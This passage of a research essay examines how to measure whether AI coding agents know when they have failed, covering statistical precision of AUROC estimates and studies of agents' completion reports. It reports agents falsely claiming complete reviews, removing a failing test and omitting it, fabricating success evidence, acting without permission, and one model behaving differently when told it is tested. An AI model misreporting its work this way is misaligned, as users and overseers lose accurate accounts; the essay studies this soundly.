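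GPT's estimates before the coding runs had an area of 0.62, based on 35 successes and 65 failures. The formula gives a standard error of 0.06 and a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.74. Kaddour and colleagues got almost the same interval, 0.50 to 0.75, by resampling their data. The estimates could therefore have been anywhere from useless to fairly informative.

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take roughly 550 tasks at the same success rate, more than the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 between two agents' areas would require about 2,300 tasks per agent if the two sets of results were independent. Using the same tasks for both agents can reduce this number, because some of the chance variation then affects both areas alike. But even success rates can be hard to separate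 with 500 tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compared 29 pairs of leading entries on SWE-bench Verified and could not reliably separate any of them.

The rarer outcome, whether success or failure, limits how precisely the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) can be estimated. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' revised benchmark, so it failed only four. If its AUROC were 0.75, the standard error would be about 0.10, which is larger than with Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks.

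Label errors make small samples a bigger problem. If they multiply an area's distance from 0.5 by 0.7, it takes about twice as many tasks (1 / 0.7²) to tell the area from chance. Correcting for the errors doesn't help, because the correction also widens the interval. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve, which was promoting its own coding benchmark, found wrong verdicts in about a third of the SWE-bench Pro runs it reviewed. If a third of both the successes and the failures in GPT's data had wrong labels, unrelated to confidence, the factor would be one third and the corrected area would be 0.86. But the interval would run from 0.50 to beyond the maximum of 1, so we could learn almost nothing from the data.

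### Why repeated runs count for less

The Hanley–McNeil formula assumes that every run is independent. If an evaluator runs each of 100 tasks ten times and enters all 1,000 runs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.019 instead of 0.06. But if the agent always has the same outcome and confidence on a given task, the extra 900 runs add no information, and the true standard error is still 0.06.

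Real agents fall between these extremes. For a simple average such as the success rate, m runs per task are worth as much as this many independent runs:

total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × correlation between runs of the same task)

With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 1,000 runs provide about as much information as 182 independent runs. More repeats of the same tasks could never raise that above 200, but new tasks could. Repeats are still needed to compute within-task areas.

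Steps within a run depend on each other even more, because they all share one success label. Thousands of steps from Hathidara's recordings of online shopping would be only as informative as the runs they came from. Hathidara acknowledges that the intervals for recorded runs, computed by resampling individual steps, understate the uncertainty.

The remedy is to resample whole tasks, which is called the *cluster bootstrap*. From 100 tasks, the evaluator draws 100 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator calculates the area from all the runs and steps of the drawn tasks, repeats the process perhaps 2,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two agents or two prompts, the evaluator uses the same draw for both and records the difference in area each time.

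Hathidara did this for the live household agents. For one trained version, the pooled area over the first three steps rose by 0.10, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.13. The within-task area changed by −0.09, with an interval of −0.26 to +0.06. The second interval is wide because only seven tasks had both a success and a failure before and after training. Even that interval is unreliable, since the bootstrap can only resample those seven tasks. The paper also reports about 100 such before-and-after comparisons. If training had no effect, we would expect about five to look significant by chance.

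Tasks can also be related. The 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro come from only 11 code repositories, and an agent may judge its work well in one repository and badly in another. An evaluator who wants to predict how well the agent will judge its work in new repositories should resample whole repositories, but 11 are too few for a precise estimate.

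## When a completion report does not show what the agent believes

More tasks and better labels help little if an agent never states its confidence. Most agents end a run by reporting that the work is done. Whether an agent reports this depends on how well it can tell good work from bad and on how much evidence it needs before claiming success. One yes/no claim per run is not enough to separate these two factors.

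### One claim, one point on the curve

Suppose agent A claims success on 95% of its successes and 85% of its failures, while agent B does so on 60% and 36%. Each agent has one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and therefore one point on its type-2 ROC curve. If the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the two agents have the same d′:

Agent A: d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.85) = 0.61

Agent B: d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.36) = 0.61

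By this measure, the agents are equally good at telling their successes from their failures, and A just has a lower threshold for claiming success. But A's user still receives more than twice as many false claims of success, 85 per 100 failures compared with 36 for B's user.

The agents are equal only if the two bell curves have the same width. The table gives the area under the curve for other shapes through the same points. A slope of 0.78, which Cacioli found for one small model's answers to trivia questions, means the evidence varies more on successes than on failures, and a slope of 1.28 means the reverse.

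| Area under the curve | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines through the point | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Bell curves of equal width | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Bell curves with a slope of 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Bell curves with a slope of 1.28 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Agent A can score higher than B, lower or the same, depending on the shape we assume for the ROC curve, and we can't test that assumption using the claims. Without it, the area under A's curve could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.96, because more than 80% of A's success–failure pairs are ties.

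Real completion claims have the same problem. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 software projects, each a series of 5 to 15 requested steps that build on the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests graded each step. In a sample of 2,157 final reports, agents claimed completion and named no shortcoming in 73% of the steps they passed and 52% of those they failed. These rates give a d′ of about 0.56 if the distributions for passed and failed steps have equal widths, and an area under the ROC curve of about 0.61 if straight lines connect the single measured point to the corners. Because 65% of all steps failed, 57% of these unqualified claims were false.

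That single point combines nine very different models. When Claude Opus 5.5 claimed completion, it was wrong 26% of the time, against 82% for Grok 4.7. Much of this gap comes from skill, since Opus failed 43% of its steps and Grok 86%. After adjusting for these failure rates, Opus claimed completion about twice as often on passed steps as on failed ones, and Grok about 1.4 times as often. This ratio still depends on the threshold as well as sensitivity, so it is 1.1 for agent A and 1.7 for agent B even though they have the same d′.

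Agents can do much better when they can see the result of their work. In *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote code to control a simulated two-armed robot, looked at the scene through its cameras and decided when the task was complete. GPT-6 Astra claimed success on 54 of its 55 successes and 3 of its 20 failures, which gives a straight-line area of 0.92. Claude Opus 5 had an area of 0.82 with the researchers' own agent software and 0.81 with Claude Code. The tasks differ too much from those in *Multi-step SWE* for a direct comparison, and the samples are so small that one more unclaimed success would lower Astra's d′ from 3.1 to 2.8.

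### Three explanations of a false claim

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to check that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the code needed.

The agent may not have known about the fault, or it may have had some doubt, but not enough to stop it claiming success. It may also have known about the fault and reported success anyway, in which case its report did not match the knowledge its other behaviour would reveal. The analysis classifies the cause of this false claim as impossible to determine.

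The three explanations predict different observations:

| | The agent does not know | Its threshold is low | Its report does not follow what it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate confidence ratings | As high on false claims as on true ones | Lower on false claims, but above a consistent cutoff | Lower on false claims, with no consistent cutoff |
| A higher cost for false claims | Claims fall equally on successes and failures | Claims fall proportionally more on failures | Claims hardly change |
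| Transcript | No sign that the agent noticed the fault | Signs of doubt | The agent identifies the fault but leaves it out of the report |
| Internal signals | The same on true and false claims | Different, and claims follow them | Different, but claims do not follow them |

One agent can make false claims of all three kinds, so these observations describe tendencies over many runs. The three kinds also need different remedies. An agent that does not know whether it succeeded needs better ways to check its work, while one with a low threshold for claiming success needs a reason to be more cautious.

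### Separate ratings and changed stakes

The simplest test is to ask the agent for a probability of success along with its usual report. Suppose an agent gives 90% when its claim of success is true and 50% when it is false, and claims success whenever its estimate is above 30%. Its estimates help distinguish success from failure, but its threshold for claiming success is low. If it instead reports success on a run it rates at 10% and admits a problem on one it rates at 40%, something other than its estimate determines what it reports.

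The order of the questions matters, because an agent that has just announced success may rate the run highly to stay consistent. Asking a fresh copy of the model avoids this, but the copy may lack the agent's history. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, fresh copies could barely tell working patches from failed ones. This fits the first explanation, but an agent that had seen its own tests fail could have known more.

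Another artifact appears if we study only the runs on which the agent claimed success and ask whether its ratings separate the true claims from the false ones. If agents A and B rated their evidence perfectly, with bell curves of equal width, the area under the ROC curve among their claimed successes would be about 0.64 for A and 0.60 for B. B would seem worse at recognizing its false claims only because its higher threshold for claiming success had already removed the obvious failures.

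Researchers could vary the penalty for false claims instead of asking for ratings. Each penalty level would add a point to the curve, using only yes/no claims. If a penalty made agent A behave like agent B, its rate of success claims would fall by 49 percentage points on failures and 35 on successes. In simpler tasks, Servajean and Servajean shifted models' thresholds by warning them that one of two answers was risky.

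Evidence from longer tasks is less direct. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that its author calls very tentative. When Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was told that its environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which it took a forbidden or unintended shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. The same statement barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 probably had some information about which actions were shortcuts, since it avoided them when told of the test. But the experiment counted shortcuts, not false completion claims, which might respond differently.

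*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 models on tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files. Agents guessed results, switched to other sources without permission or made up files. Prompts intended to prevent this reduced it only a little. A missing file usually produces an error message, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation for many of these cases. The small effect of the prompts is weaker evidence against a low threshold for reporting success, because a prompt may not give the agent enough reason to raise it.

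### OverclaimBench

It is easier to check whether an agent did the work it reports than whether it succeeded. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, which compares what agents report having read with what their transcripts record. Its five scenarios are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a review of mathematical proofs and the planning of a software team's work. Each has 100 to 519 files and one to four planted defects. All the files fit within the proprietary models' context windows, so limited context does not explain why those models skipped some.

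The researchers ran 12 models 20 times on each of five scenarios, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of them, which left 1,140 runs. They asked each agent to explain the scope of its review. A file counted as read if at least one line unique to it had entered the agent's context. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. Another model then compared the reports from those runs with the list of unread files.

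| Report after an incomplete review | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, and between 59% and 96% for each model. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled" all 221 modules of a program but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

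The ranking of models depends on whether it counts only explicit false claims or also undisclosed gaps. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, but left the gap undisclosed in another 65.9%. Claude Opus 5 made an explicit false claim in 59.0% of its incomplete runs but had none in which it merely omitted the gap, so its combined total was the lowest.

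This measure compares the agent's report with a record of its actions, so it doesn't require inferring intent. If an agent reports reading a file that it never opened, the report is false whether the agent lied, forgot or never checked. The measure also doesn't depend on how good the review was. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) likewise points out that a report can misdescribe the work even when the task succeeds.

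For the same reason, OverclaimBench does not measure sensitivity. Success would have to mean that the review was complete, so measuring sensitivity would require knowing how often agents claim completeness on both complete and incomplete reviews. The benchmark classifies reports only for incomplete reviews, so it gives a false-alarm rate of 52.8% but no hit rate, and a point on a ROC curve requires both. d′ would be 0 if agents also claimed completeness on 52.8% of their complete reviews, and about 1.6 if they did so on 95%.

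Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that had read something from every file. The misses depended largely on what the agents had read and were not caused by the false claims. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), partly because many of these runs came from the difficult proof review, but they did warn their users that the review was incomplete.

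Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents report more honestly when they must share the reading with subagents, which are copies that the main agent directs. Across six models, requiring subagents raised the share of incomplete runs with misleading reports from 80.7% to 93.8%. But it cut the number of incomplete runs from 342 to 195 out of 600, so misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs. The runs that remained incomplete may have been different in kind, so the higher percentage does not show that subagents make an agent less honest.

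Smyth and colleagues designed the scenarios to require thorough reading, after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They caution against applying the rates to agent work in general.

### Whether agents know that their reports mislead

*Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (2026), a post by the same team, raises this question, but the paper's measurements do not answer it. The agent's context contained the record of opened files, so the agent had the information it needed for an accurate report, but it may have written the report without consulting that record. An agent that used subagents might also have trusted their summaries. However, Claude Opus 5 and the GPT models never used subagents in the main experiment, and they still gave misleading reports in most of their incomplete runs.

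One of the paper's follow-up checks fits the first explanation better. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof to approve, in some runs the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, approved the proof, and reported that it had checked the proof line by line. It may have recognised a familiar argument without noticing that the text was different.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a task, because graders often cannot tell whether an agent did the work or only reported doing it. Such training could lower an agent's threshold for reporting completion or make its reports independent of its evidence. They did not test either possibility.

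The clearest cases of the third explanation come from agents' written reasoning. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one session, moments before writing its report, the agent mentioned in its reasoning a failing test that it had removed. It then reported that it had converted the tests and did not mention the removal.

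The point at which an agent starts fabricating can also indicate whether it knows it has failed. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), coding agents fabricated success, with false evidence to support it, in 26% of failed runs. The fabrication began when the run could no longer succeed. An agent with no information about its failure would have no reason to start then, so the timing is evidence against simple ignorance, at least in those runs.

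Other transcripts are more ambiguous. Zeng and colleagues describe an agent that saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required zero. The agent accepted the result because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. It had seen evidence of the fault, but it may have sincerely concluded that nothing was wrong.

Showing that an agent was deliberately deceptive would require still more evidence. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reviewed 16 models that each worked in a shared environment for dozens to hundreds of hours. It found many self-serving falsehoods, but no case in which an agent said in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied. The lack of such cases proves little by itself, since an agent doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its report.

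### Stated confidence and internal signals

Internal signals might contain information that an agent's report leaves out. A researcher can ask "Did the run succeed?" and read the probability that the model gives to "yes" instead of "no". This gives a graded score, so the researcher can vary the cutoff and plot a whole ROC curve instead of a single point. If the score separates successes from failures well but the agent answers "yes" to nearly everything, the agent has information about whether it succeeded but a low threshold for answering "yes".

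Comparisons so far suggest that stated confidence leaves out some information. Steyvers and Peters found that word probabilities were more informative than stated confidence. Zhang, Xiong and Wu found that a predictor built largely on word probabilities was also more informative, though task difficulty may explain part of its advantage.

A classifier trained on a model's internal state might find a pattern that predicts failure but that the model never uses when it writes a report. To test this, a researcher could strengthen or weaken the pattern and see whether the agent's separate ratings and its completion claims both change. If only the ratings changed, that would be good evidence that the claims do not depend on the same information.
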